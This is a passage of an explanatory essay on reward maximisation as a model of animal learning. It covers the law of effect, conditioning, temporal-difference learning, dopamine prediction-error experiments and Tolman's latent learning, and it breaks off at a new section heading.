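# Reward maximisation as a model of animal learning, and the failures animals and machines share

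## What it means to say that an animal maximises reward

Reinforcement learning means learning which actions to take from a signal of how good the outcome was, without a teacher to show which action was right. *Reinforcement Learning* (Collins, 2024) describes how the term's use differs between disciplines. Cognitive scientists use it for the way animals, including humans, learn to make choices that bring reward and avoid punishment. Computer scientists use it for a class of problems and the algorithms that solve them, and neuroscientists use it for a network of brain regions through which past rewards influence later choices.

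Psychologists worked out the basic idea of learning from reward through experiments on animals around 1900, and mathematicians and engineers formalised it in the second half of the twentieth century. In the 1990s neuroscientists applied the mathematics to the brain, where it seemed to fit the firing of cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine. The methods have since spread well beyond the laboratory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers their use in recommendation systems, marketplaces and the later stages of training language models. Researchers in all these fields often say that an animal, like a program, maximises reward. The phrase is convenient but ambiguous, and much of the ambiguity goes back to the experiments behind it.

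### Cats, dogs and the law of effect

Edward Thorndike was 23, with two years of psychology behind him, when he ran the experiments that made his name (Clark, 2019, *Comparative Psychology and the Objectification of Mind*). In the study he published in June 1898, he said his aim was to find the origins of human mental faculties by studying animals. Most evidence on animal intelligence was then anecdotal, and Thorndike complained that people tell stories about the dog that finds its way home but not about the hundreds that get lost. He shut hungry cats in slatted wooden boxes about 20 inches long, put food outside in view, and timed their escapes. Depending on the box, the cat could open the door by pulling a wire loop, turning a button or pressing a lever.

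Thorndike shut cats in a box with a door that opened when they hit a loop. A cat new to the box squeezed at the gaps, bit the bars and clawed at whatever it could reach until it hit the loop by accident. Thorndike fed it and later put it back. One cat took 160 seconds to get out the first time, 30 the second, 90 the third, and 7 by the twenty-fourth. The times fell unevenly, and the cat never seemed to grasp how the door worked. In one box, licking had no mechanical effect on the door, but Thorndike let the cat out whenever it licked itself. Cats learned that too, although the lick gradually shrank to a quick turn of the head.

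Thorndike generalised from such results to the law of effect. When an animal responds to a situation in several ways, responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur, while those followed by discomfort become less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. The law would be hard to test on a cat if satisfaction meant a feeling, so Thorndike defined it by behaviour, as a state that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. He did not equate satisfaction with what is good for the animal, and pointed out that people find overeating and drunkenness very satisfying.

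The law does not refer to the best available action or require the cat to be thinking of food when it reaches for the loop, though readers tend to add both ideas.

Ivan Pavlov's dogs showed a different kind of learning. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) describes moving the opening of a dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek so that he could count the drops of saliva. When he started a metronome that the dog had learned to associate with food, saliva began to flow after 9 seconds, and eleven drops fell within 45 seconds. The dog also turned towards the place where food usually appeared and licked its lips. Food put directly into the mouth produced saliva in 1 to 2 seconds. Pavlov called this inborn response an unconditioned reflex and the learned response to the metronome a conditioned one. Dogs even had to learn to salivate at the sight of food. Puppies that a Dr Zitovich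 had raised on milk alone did not salivate at bread or meat until they had eaten it several times.

In Pavlov's procedure the food comes whatever the dog does, whereas Thorndike's cat has to do something to get it. Skinner (1937), in *Two Types of Conditioned Reflex*, used this difference to define two types of conditioning. Both use a reinforcer, an event such as the delivery of food that changes the strength of behaviour. The reinforcer depends on a stimulus in Pavlovian (or classical) conditioning and on a response in operant (or instrumental) conditioning. Skinner introduced the word "operant" for behaviour that no identifiable stimulus triggers.

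Two critics, Konorski and Miller, had objected that many responses never occur spontaneously, which would leave the experimenter with nothing to reinforce. Skinner answered by building the response in stages. He would reward a rat for approaching the lever, then only for lifting its nose towards it, then for raising the front of its body, touching the lever and finally pressing it. A rat could learn by the same method to press with a force of 100 grams, although without this training rats seldom exceeded 20.

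An animal can maximise reward only in operant conditioning, where the reward depends on what it does. In Pavlovian conditioning, a dog that predicts its food perfectly gets exactly as much as a dog that predicts nothing. In practice, though, the two kinds of learning occur together. Skinner conceded that if a stimulus always elicits a response, food that depends on either one will accompany both.

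### The formal problem

The mathematical theory simplifies the operant case. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) illustrates it with a foraging bird. At each step the bird is in some state, such as a particular field at a particular time of day. It takes an action, such as flying to the next field, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A reward function is the rule that maps states and actions to rewards. The usual assumption is that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so if the bird emptied a field yesterday, today's state must include a record of that visit.

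A policy is the bird's rule for choosing: it gives a probability for each action in each state. The problem is to find the policy that maximises the expected value of the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the present step, r₁ the reward on the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and if γ is 1, a worm next week is worth as much as a worm now. We use the expected value of the sum because both the bird's choices and their results may depend on chance.

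Jensen offers three interpretations of discounting. The learner may value near rewards more than later ones. Or each step may carry a fixed probability, 1 − γ, that the episode ends or the environment changes, so later rewards deserve less weight because they may never come. Or discounting may be a technical device that makes the learner's estimates less noisy, which fits engineers' habit of dropping it when they test a trained system. The interpretation affects how we judge an animal's behaviour. A bird that takes a small worm now over a large one later is short-sighted if nothing threatens the large worm, but sensible if a hawk often does.

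Value is the total discounted reward that a learner can expect from some point onwards. In the standard definitions that Rawat gives, the value of a state is the total the learner can expect if it starts in that state and follows a fixed policy. The value of an action is the total it can expect if it takes that action first and then follows the policy.

A rat in a two-armed maze makes this concrete. Suppose that the left arm is short and yields 2 pellets on the first step after the junction. The right arm is longer and yields nothing on the first step, nothing on the second and 3 pellets on the third. The run then ends. Let each pellet produce a reward of 1, and let γ be 0.9. Turning left has a value of 2. Turning right has a value of

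0 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 3) = 2.43

so the best policy is to turn right, and under that policy the junction itself has a value of 2.43. For a rat that turns each way half the time, the junction is worth only about 2.2. If γ falls to 0.8, the right arm drops to 0.64 × 3 = 1.92 and the best policy is to turn left, although the maze and the pellets are exactly as before.

A learner can choose an action in two ways. Model-free learning stores how good each action has proved. A model-free rat might have stored a value of 2 for turning left and 2.43 for turning right from earlier runs. If an experimenter empties the right arm, the value for turning right falls only after the rat goes there and finds nothing. Model-based learning stores what each action leads to and uses that to work out the best one. A model-based rat that saw the empty food cup at the end of the right arm could recalculate and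 turn left on its next run. Model-free choice needs less computation at the junction but is less flexible.

The example also tacitly assumes that each pellet produces a reward of 1. In the formal sense, reward is the number in the sum rather than the food itself, and in an animal it is whatever brain signal serves as that number. A rat that has just eaten may get much less reward from the same pellet.

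### Three claims in one sentence

Saying that a rat maximises reward can mean three things. The optimality claim is that the rat's behaviour earns as much reward as possible. The mechanism claim is that the rat learned its behaviour from reward signals. The motive claim is that the rat wants reward itself, so food pellets matter to it only as a way of getting the reward signal.

Early theorists of learning disagreed about what reinforcers do. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 7 Summary*, part of a textbook on learning, Thorndike held that satisfaction stamps in a connection between stimulus and response. Edward Tolman held that animals mostly learn how stimuli go together and can do so without reinforcers. He thought reinforcers matter for motivating performance. Tolman's view counts against the mechanism claim, at least as a general account of learning. It does not establish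 the motive claim, because a rat that runs for food wants the food, which is different from wanting the signal that food produces.

Each of the three claims can be true without the other two. Three imaginary rats at the junction of the same maze illustrate this, with γ back at 0.9 so that the right arm is worth more.

A rat from a strain that turns right by instinct will earn the maximum reward on every run of a maze when the reward is always on the right, so it is true that the rat behaves optimally. But it learned nothing from reward and isn't seeking it, since it would turn right even if the maze were empty.

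A different rat has no such instinct. It happened to turn left on its first few runs, found 2 pellets each time, and now always turns left at the junction. The law of effect describes this rat exactly, so the mechanism claim is true of it. But the rat earns 2 when it could earn 2.43, and it turns left out of habit, with no further aim.

The remaining rat would be harder to find in a laboratory. It wants the reward signal itself, and would give up pellets for an electrode that produced the same signal. It has never run this maze. It smells other rats in the left arm, infers that the left arm gives the most reward, and goes there. The claim about motive is true of this rat, but it chose by inference rather than from past reward, and it chose wrongly.

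Real animals are unlikely to be such pure cases, but the example shows why evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for another. Each claim also has its own difficulties.

An experimenter has to know the reward function to test the optimality claim. Collins notes that research on animal and human learning typically assumes it is known, although what an animal's reward function is remains an open question. Suppose that each step of running reduces the habitual rat's reward by 0.3 units. The left arm is then worth 1.7 and the right arm about 1.62, so the turn that looked like a mistake is optimal. An observer who can choose such penalties after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour look optimal, a problem that also affects the thesis that reward suffices for intelligence. The optimality claim therefore has content only if the experimenter fixes the reward function beforehand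 or measures it independently.

Rawat contrasts economists, who mostly try to infer what people are pursuing from their choices, with engineers, who usually take the objective as given and look for a policy that achieves it. Researchers who study animal behaviour are arguably in the economists' position, even when they use the engineers' equations.

The mechanism claim is easier to test, because an experimenter can change what follows a response and see whether the response changes. Skinner's rats, which pressed five times harder than they otherwise would, are good evidence that consequences shape behaviour, but weaker evidence that the brain uses a single number to do it. Collins also warns that reinforcement learning algorithms are flexible enough to fit choices that depend on other processes, such as short-term working memory, which a person might use to hold the last few outcomes. An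 algorithm can therefore fit an animal's choices closely even if the animal is doing something else.

Ordinary feeding experiments do little to test the claim about motive, because the pellet and the signal arrive together. A rat that wants the pellet behaves just like a rat that wants the signal, and only an experiment that separates the two could show which it wants.

For machines, designers write the learning rule and specify the reward, so the mechanism claim is true by construction of a program trained this way. The program may still not be optimal, since Rawat cautions that the algorithms can converge on inferior policies without any diagnostic sign. Neither fact establishes whether such a program could also come to want reward.

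Two questions remain. The first is which of the three claims are true of animals, and for which parts of their behaviour. The second is whether an animal's failures can teach us anything about a machine's. A rat that keeps turning left and a program that keeps choosing an inferior option may share a learning rule, in which case a remedy for one might well help the other, or their similar behaviour may have unrelated causes.

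## Learning from prediction errors, and what dopamine shows

Leon Kamin showed in the late 1960s that a rat can experience a cue and an outcome together many times and learn almost nothing about the cue. Thorndike's and Pavlov's results suggest that an animal will connect a response or a cue with food if the two occur close together often enough, and early researchers assumed this was true of cues. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the end of that assumption to Kamin's work.

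Researchers call the effect blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a light comes before food. The experimenter then plays a sound together with the light, and food follows as before. When the sound later comes on alone, the rat behaves as if the sound meant nothing, although it was as close in time to the food as the light was. A rat that wasn't first trained on the light does learn about the sound. Blocking also fails if the experimenter changes the food when the sound first appears, by giving more of it or food with a different taste. The rat seems to learn about a new cue only if the food is surprising in some way.

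### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula in 1972. Each cue has an associative strength V, which stands for how much of the outcome the animal expects from that cue. After every trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes by

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

Here λ (lambda) is the strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what came and what the animal expected. The learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that error the animal corrects on one trial. The original rule has separate factors for how noticeable the cue and the outcome are, which α combines here.

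Suppose cue A is trained with λ at 1 and α at 0.3. On the first trial A has no strength, so the error is 1 and A gains 0.3. On the second the error is 0.7, so A gains 0.21 and reaches 0.51. Each trial removes 30% of the remaining error, so after ten trials A's strength is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, which leaves an error of about 0.028. If cue B is then presented together with A, the rule changes both cues by the same amount. They split the remaining error, so B can gain only about 0.014 however many trials follow. If A and B had been trained together from the start, each would have reached 0.5.

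Doubling the food when B first appears raises λ to 2. The error is then about 1.03 and B can gain about 0.51, so the rule also explains why a bigger reward prevents blocking.

Dudhabhate and Costa list the rule's weaknesses, several of which were clear from the start. It cannot explain why animals are slow to learn about a cue they have often met without consequence. It treats each trial as a single unit, so it cannot describe when within the trial an animal expects food. It also makes wrong predictions about chains of cues. If an experimenter plays a tone before a light that already predicts food, but gives no food on those trials, the tone can come to produce the learned response too. In the formula, λ is 0 on those trials and the light contributes 0.97, so the error is negative and the tone should end up with negative strength.

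### Temporal-difference learning

The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto dealt with both problems in the 1980s by replacing trials with moments. In temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, the learner holds a value for each state. At every step it computes

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

and then adds αδ to V(now). The error δ (delta) compares the learner's old estimate with a slightly better informed one, made up of the reward r that has just arrived and the discounted value of the state that the learner has reached. The learner can therefore correct itself at once. It doesn't have to wait until all the rewards are in and then remember which of its earlier predictions to change.

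In a simple example, a monkey sees a light, waits through a short pause and then gets juice worth a reward of 1. For simplicity, γ is 1, α is 0.3 and every value starts at zero. On the first trial, the step from light to pause produces no error because the pause has no value yet. The juice then produces an error of 1, which raises the value of the pause to 0.3. On the second trial, the step from light to pause produces an error of 0.3, which raises the value of the light to 0.09, and the juice produces an error of 0.7. On the third trial, the light rises to about 0.22 and the pause to about 0.66. Over further trials, value continues to spread backwards from the juice, and the values of the light and the pause both approach 1.

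By then the juice produces no error. If the light comes without warning, the moment before it has a value near zero, so the error now occurs when the light appears. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 at the moment it was due.

The same calculation applies to chains of cues. A tone that comes before the light gains value from the light, because V(next) enters the error just as reward does. Programmers used this method to train programs that played backgammon and chess at a high level.

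This explanation requires the learner to know how much time has passed since the light. A chess program can read its state off the board, but nothing in the monkey's surroundings changes between the light and the juice. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) assumed that a cue sets off a series of internal markers, one active exactly one time step after the light, another exactly two steps after it, and so on, each with its own adjustable weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do this, and much of the later argument is about that assumption.

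### Dopamine neurons as an error signal

The 1997 paper became famous because it matched the TD error to recordings from the brain. Wolfram Schultz had spent more than a decade recording single cells in the midbrains of awake monkeys. He recorded from the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, whose cells release dopamine into areas involved in movement and motivation. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on.

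Before training, the cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells still fired at the light, but their firing fell well below its resting rate exactly when the juice should have come. That was more than a second after the light, and no outside event marked the moment. These three responses at the time of the juice match the errors of +1, 0 and −1 in the worked example.

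Schultz and colleagues reported that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons showed these responses. A small piece of apple had much the same effect as juice, which is consistent with a signal that reflects how good an outcome is but not what it is. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the same bursts. New and startling stimuli did for the first few presentations, which a pure reward prediction error would not obviously explain.

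Since dopamine was proposed to carry the reward prediction error, other laboratories have found similar signals in several species and with different recording methods. Psychiatrists have also used the idea to redescribe disorders, for instance addiction as a prediction error that never vanishes. But recordings show only that the signal and learning occur together. The cells might signal an error that another part of the brain uses, or an error that isn't used at all.

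Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this with blocking. Rats first learned that a sound meant they could get sugar water by putting their heads in a port. The experimenters then added a light to the sound and gave the same sugar as before. The rats now fully expected the sugar, so they should learn little about the light, and their dopamine neurons would normally stay quiet when the sugar arrived. The experimenters had genetically modified these neurons to respond to laser light, and at that moment they switched them on for one second through an optical fibre. If a burst of dopamine works as a prediction error, this false error should make the rats learn about the light.

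When the light later came on alone, the rats stimulated during trials spent more time in the port than either control group. One control group got the laser but lacked the gene that makes the cells respond to it. The other had the gene and got the same stimulation, but between trials, so the timing of the dopamine mattered and not just the amount. The difference was clear on the first test trial but only a trend over all three (p = 0.055), so the result is weaker than its reputation suggests.

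In a supporting experiment, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar with water, which should produce a negative prediction error and make the rats stop responding. Rats whose dopamine neurons were activated by a laser as the water arrived kept responding for longer than the others, and they still reached the port faster the next day, with the laser off.

To test whether the laser simply made the sugar more pleasant, the researchers stimulated rats while they drank one of two equally liked flavours. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, which is evidence against this explanation. But if dopamine adds value to whatever came before it, one might expect it to add some to the flavour.

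Later experiments added to this difficulty. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events went together, sometimes with reward and sometimes without. The rats learned what each cue led to, even if that was only another worthless cue, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. Dopamine caused learning in both sets of experiments, but in Sharpe and colleagues' work the rats seemed to be learning the structure of the task rather than storing a value for each cue.

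### Signals that do not fit

Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives many dopamine fibres, rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects. Researchers reported these ramps in 2013. In the standard theory, an expected reward produces no prediction error during the approach, so dopamine should not rise. Some researchers took the ramps as a sign that dopamine reflects value or motivation instead of error.

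Defenders of the theory reply that if an animal's estimate of value climbs more and more steeply as the goal gets nearer, the difference between V(next) and V(now) grows with each step. Dudhabhate and Costa call this a straightforward tweak that leaves the core of the theory unchanged. It may well be right, but a theory that can predict either a ramp or a flat line, depending on the shape of a value curve nobody has measured, is harder to test than the one Schultz and colleagues proposed.

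A different sort of problem is that dopamine neurons vary. Even in 1997, between a fifth and nearly half did not show the pattern, and researchers have since found cells that respond to movement or to recent history. The classic error signal seems strongest in the path from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. Even where it is strong, some cells respond when one reward replaces another of equal worth, although an error calculated from worth alone would be zero. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, also found that dopamine release followed errors in predicting neutral cues while rats were learning without any reward (latent learning).

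In *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model*, Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023) defend the idea of prediction errors but argue that they don't all come from a single sequence of moments. They propose that the brain runs several predictions in parallel, each with its own errors.

At least one dopamine signal seems unrelated to reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a burst of tones and go left or right depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. In the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens, dopamine behaved roughly like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, further back, it rose when the mouse moved towards the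 side opposite the recording site and hardly responded to reward.

The signal reflected more than movement. It shrank over training as the sounds came to predict what the mouse would do. It was smaller if the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound, and it grew again when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise. An unexpectedly large or small reward made no significant difference to it. Greenstreet and colleagues concluded that the signal is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it was likely to do in that situation.

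The signal also contributes to learning. Mice without dopamine neurons in that region learned more slowly and never became as accurate. When the experimenters stimulated dopamine release there as a mouse chose a response to a sound, the mouse became more likely to repeat that choice for that sound. A system like this can't find the better option by itself, since it strengthens good and bad choices alike. In the paper's model, reward errors first guide the mouse to the right response, and action errors then make that response stable. So a mouse might keep making a choice partly because it was once rewarded and partly because the mouse has made it so often.

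### Learning backwards from the reward

Most of these findings leave room for a reward prediction error somewhere in the brain. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) challenged the theory in the nucleus accumbens, where it is strongest. They proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back after something important happens, such as the arrival of food, and searching their memory for what came before.

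Suppose that a tone sounds 100 times a day and food comes 10 times, always just after a tone. Looking forward, food follows the tone only 10% of the time. Looking back, a tone came before the food every time. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, turns one figure into the other:

p(food | tone) = p(tone | food) × p(food) / p(tone) = 1 × 10/100 = 0.1

An animal that learns backwards needs to update the link only when food arrives, 10 times a day rather than 100. In the full model, called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), the animal checks whether the cue comes before reward more often than expected by chance, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Jeong and colleagues showed in simulations that ANCCR also reproduces blocking and other classic results, so we can't use those results to choose between the two theories.

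They therefore looked for situations where the theories predict different results, and ran eleven tests in mice. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the drops grew with experience in every mouse, whereas a reward prediction error should have been largest at the start, when the drops were most surprising, and then fallen slightly. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the increase was not just due to their discovering that they liked sugar.

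In another test, the mice had learned that sugar came 3 seconds after a tone, and the experimenters permanently changed the delay to 9 seconds. Under TD learning, dopamine should dip at 3 seconds, when the sugar fails to come, but it didn't. When the experimenters stopped giving sugar altogether, the mice stopped licking at the tone, but the tone kept triggering dopamine release long afterwards. The experimenters also suppressed dopamine between the second of two cues and the reward. They calculated that this would prevent a TD learner from learning anything, but every mouse learned the task.

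TD learning needs an assumption about which states the animal distinguishes, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out every possible set of states. They regarded this freedom to choose the states as a fault in the theory, because someone who chooses them after seeing the results can fit nearly anything.

### A tenth of the rewards, in the same time

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same laboratory, and its result is harder to answer by choosing other states. Burke and colleagues gave thirsty mice a quarter-second tone, followed about a second later by sugar water. The next tone came after an average of one minute for one group and ten minutes for another. Each group trained for about an hour a day, so the first group had 50 pairings of tone and sugar water a day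 and the second had 6. They counted a mouse as having learned when it began to lick between the tone and the sugar water.

Mice given 50 pairings a day took 94 trials on average to learn, while those given 6 took 8.8. When rewards came ten times further apart, the mice learned about ten times as much from each one, so both groups learned in the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Three more groups were tested at other intervals. In the table, the waiting time is the interval multiplied by the number of trials.

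| Time between trials | Pairings a day | Trials to learn | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 50 | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2 | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When sugar rewards came between half a minute and ten minutes apart, the number of pairings hardly mattered. The rule broke down at an hour, where mice should have learned in 1.3 trials but needed 3.6, which is still very few. In a separate experiment that used mild shocks instead of sugar, mice whose shocks came three times further apart learned to freeze at the tone in a third as many trials.

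Students know that spaced study beats cramming, and the obvious explanations for the mice are of that kind. Burke and colleagues tested several.

Mice that got 6 pairings a day at one-minute intervals learned as slowly as those that got 50, even when they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes to match the ten-minute mice's time there. So the ten-minute mice probably did not learn in fewer trials because 6 rewards a day left them thirstier or gave them more nights of sleep per reward. The rarity of their tones does not seem to explain it either, since playing other tones every minute or so did not slow them down. Chocolate milk between trials did not slow them much. They needed 12 trials with it, whereas the rule implied about 27 if every sweet drink counted as the same reward, so learning seems to depend mostly on the interval between rewards of the same kind.

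One test separated the time between rewards from the time between tones by playing a tone every minute but giving sugar after only half of the tones. These mice learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as mice that got sugar after every tone, so both groups heard roughly the same number of tones before learning. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, each tone without sugar would have undone some of the learning. The unrewarded tones did not delay the start of learning, but they did reduce the mice's eventual licking to less than half that of the other group.

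This is a problem for models that learn trial by trial. Suppose two mice train for an hour, one with 50 pairings and the other with 6. With α at 0.03, the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the tone a strength of 0.78 for the first mouse and 0.17 for the second, but the real mice learned equally well. Making α about ten times larger for the mouse with the longer waits could fix the mismatch, but nothing in the rule justifies that change.

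In TD learning, the wait between trials can also acquire value. Reward is far off during a long wait, so the tone signals a bigger improvement and should produce more learning. Burke and colleagues tried many settings of a TD model with this feature, but even the best needed more total time to learn when trials were further apart. When they set the learning rate to increase with the interval, the model did far better and came close to ANCCR, which still fitted best. They object that this change is ad hoc, because TD learning updates at every moment and so gives no principled reason for the learning rate to depend on the gap between rewards.

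In ANCCR the dependence follows from Bayes' rule. The animal has to estimate how often the tone came before food, and how common food and tones are overall, from the same stretch of the past. If food is rare, that stretch contains few rewards, so each must count for more. PsyPost's report, *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*, quotes the laboratory's head, Vijay Namboodiri, as saying that the team had expected the first experiments to disprove this prediction of their own model. That expectation is some evidence that they didn't build the model to fit the results.

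The recordings also showed that Schultz's third pattern, the dip when a reward fails to come, developed later than expected. In the mice rewarded half the time, the response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials and the dip only after about 107. In a standard TD model, the two should develop together. Burke and colleagues allow that a version in which animals learn the timing later might explain the delay.

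### The case for temporal-difference learning

Defenders say that the critics have refuted only a simple version of the theory. According to a commentary in The Transmitter on Jeong and colleagues' work, TD learning is a broad class of models, researchers already knew that the simplest ones could not fully explain dopamine, and modified ones account for some of the data said to refute the theory.

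In the worked example, the error appears first at the juice and then at earlier and earlier moments, so the dopamine burst might be expected to move gradually back towards the light. Jeong and colleagues did not find this gradual shift, though others did. Its absence would refute only TD learners without a memory trace. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) explain in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time* that a TD learner with a short memory trace of recent states can pass the error back in one jump.

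Cone and colleagues, however, think the standard model's internal time markers are implausible. An animal cannot know in advance which sights and sounds will matter, so it would need a separate series of markers ready for every one. They propose that the brain learns these markers along with the association.

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply. The researchers trained mice on a cue that predicted reward, then gave extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less at the original cue and it produced less dopamine. When a different cue came before the extra rewards, neither response changed. A purely backward count cannot easily explain this difference, because in both cases many rewards arrive without the original cue before them.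 Qian and colleagues found that ANCCR did not fit the results, but a TD model did if it represented the time between trials suitably. Neural networks trained by TD learning developed similar representations without anyone designing them, which partly answers the complaint that defenders of TD choose its states to suit the data.

The dispute has continued. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) reports that animals unlearned the link between cue and reward when given the reward without the cue, whereas giving the cue without the reward only suppressed their behaviour. This would be expected if animals learn when a reward arrives by looking back at what preceded it. Meanwhile, according to The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Naoshige Uchida's team, which also took part in the experiments with extra rewards, has mouse data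 suggesting that a circuit of just two types of neuron computes the TD error.

None of this directly answers Burke and colleagues. The most promising answer relies on the learning rate and the error being separate terms in the formula. *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates* (Mah, Golden and Constantinople, 2024) found that rats learned faster at some times than at others, but that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens did not differ with the learning rate. Dopamine might then signal the error while some other process sets how much the animal learns from it, and that process could track how rare rewards are. This would preserve the dopamine hypothesis, but it would also mean that Burke and colleagues are right about their main point, that the amount learned from a pairing is not fixed.

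Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) propose another candidate for such a process in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*. They argue that learning depends on how much information a cue gives about when reward will come. This fits the finding that spacing matters, but the mice rewarded half the time are a problem for it. Theories of this kind generally imply that those mice should need as many rewards as the others, but they needed half as many.

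### What is left of the mechanism claim

The mechanism claim, that animals learn their behaviour from reward signals, has held up well in a modest form. What an animal learns from a reward depends on what it already expected, and stimulating its dopamine neurons at the right moment makes it learn something it would otherwise have ignored. Supporters of ANCCR accept both findings, and their model includes prediction errors about how often events occur.

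The stronger claim, that the brain broadcasts a single measure of how much better or worse things went than expected and learns everything from it, is no longer tenable. Some dopamine signals track movement, some learning happens without reward, and repetition strengthens a choice whether or not it is rewarded. It is still unclear whether the signal in the nucleus accumbens is a TD error. Qian and colleagues' results support the theory, but Burke and colleagues found a regularity that its standard versions do not account for. It would help if a laboratory with no stake in ANCCR repeated the spacing experiment, and if defenders of TD learning specified the states and learning rates in their models before seeing the data.

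Much of this evidence also concerns prediction rather than choice. Burke and colleagues' mice got their sugar whether or not they licked early, so the results are much better evidence of how animals learn what a tone means than of how they learn what to do. Burke and colleagues suspect that skills that require fine discrimination or precise movement still depend on repetition.

If an animal and a program trained by TD learning both ignore a redundant cue, error correction is a plausible common cause, because there is good evidence that animals learn this way. It is a much weaker explanation for similarities that depend on how many times each has repeated something, because the number of repetitions made little difference in Burke and colleagues' mice.

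## Habits, plans and learning without reward

Most of the dopamine experiments tested how animals learn what a signal means. Mazes are better for studying how they learn what to do, and psychologists were arguing about mazes long before anyone recorded from a dopamine neuron. They agreed that a rat makes fewer wrong turns with practice. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of this research, describes the dominant theory of the time, which held that practice strengthens connections between what the rat senses and what it does. A favourite comparison was with a telephone switchboard. Tolman thought the rat was instead learning the layout of the maze.

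### Rats that learned a maze before it held food

In an experiment published in 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, another never found any, and the third found food only from day 11 onwards. A plot of the data in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows errors falling steadily in the rats that always found food. The third group's errors dropped sharply on day 12, after a single meal in the maze. Until then, it had done about as badly as the group that never found food. Tolman called this latent learning. The rats had already learned a good deal about the maze but had had no reason to use it.

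Learning from reward alone does not easily explain the speed of the change. The simplest temporal-difference learner passes value back one step per run, so after one meal it would have learned only about the last turn before the food. A learner with a memory trace could credit every turn in the run at once, but that would include the wrong turns.

The experiment shows that rats can learn a maze without food, but it doesn't prove that animals can learn without reinforcement. The plot shows that even the rats that never found food improved slightly over the 17 days, and something else may have rewarded them, such as getting out of the maze at the end. Textbooks often treat the experiment as proof anyway. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and listed this among their persistent errors.

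Robert Jensen also objects to the idea that only a "cognitive map", Tolman's term for the rat's knowledge of the layout, could explain the result. One alternative is a successor representation, a stored estimate of how often each place leads to each other place. When food turns up somewhere, the learner multiplies these estimates by the new reward to get values for the whole maze at once, without planning a route. The estimates depend on how the animal moved around beforehand, so different kinds of exploration should help it to different degrees. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) describes some evidence for this from an older study by Karn and Munn, in which the way rats spent their time before the food appeared significantly affected how they learned afterwards.

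Another of Tolman's famous results has held up less well. In his 1946 "sunburst" maze, rats that had learned a roundabout path to food seemed to choose a direct one when the old path was blocked. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis by Duvelle and Grieves, found that the experiment replicates poorly and offers little evidence that rats take such shortcuts.

### Ten drops of water

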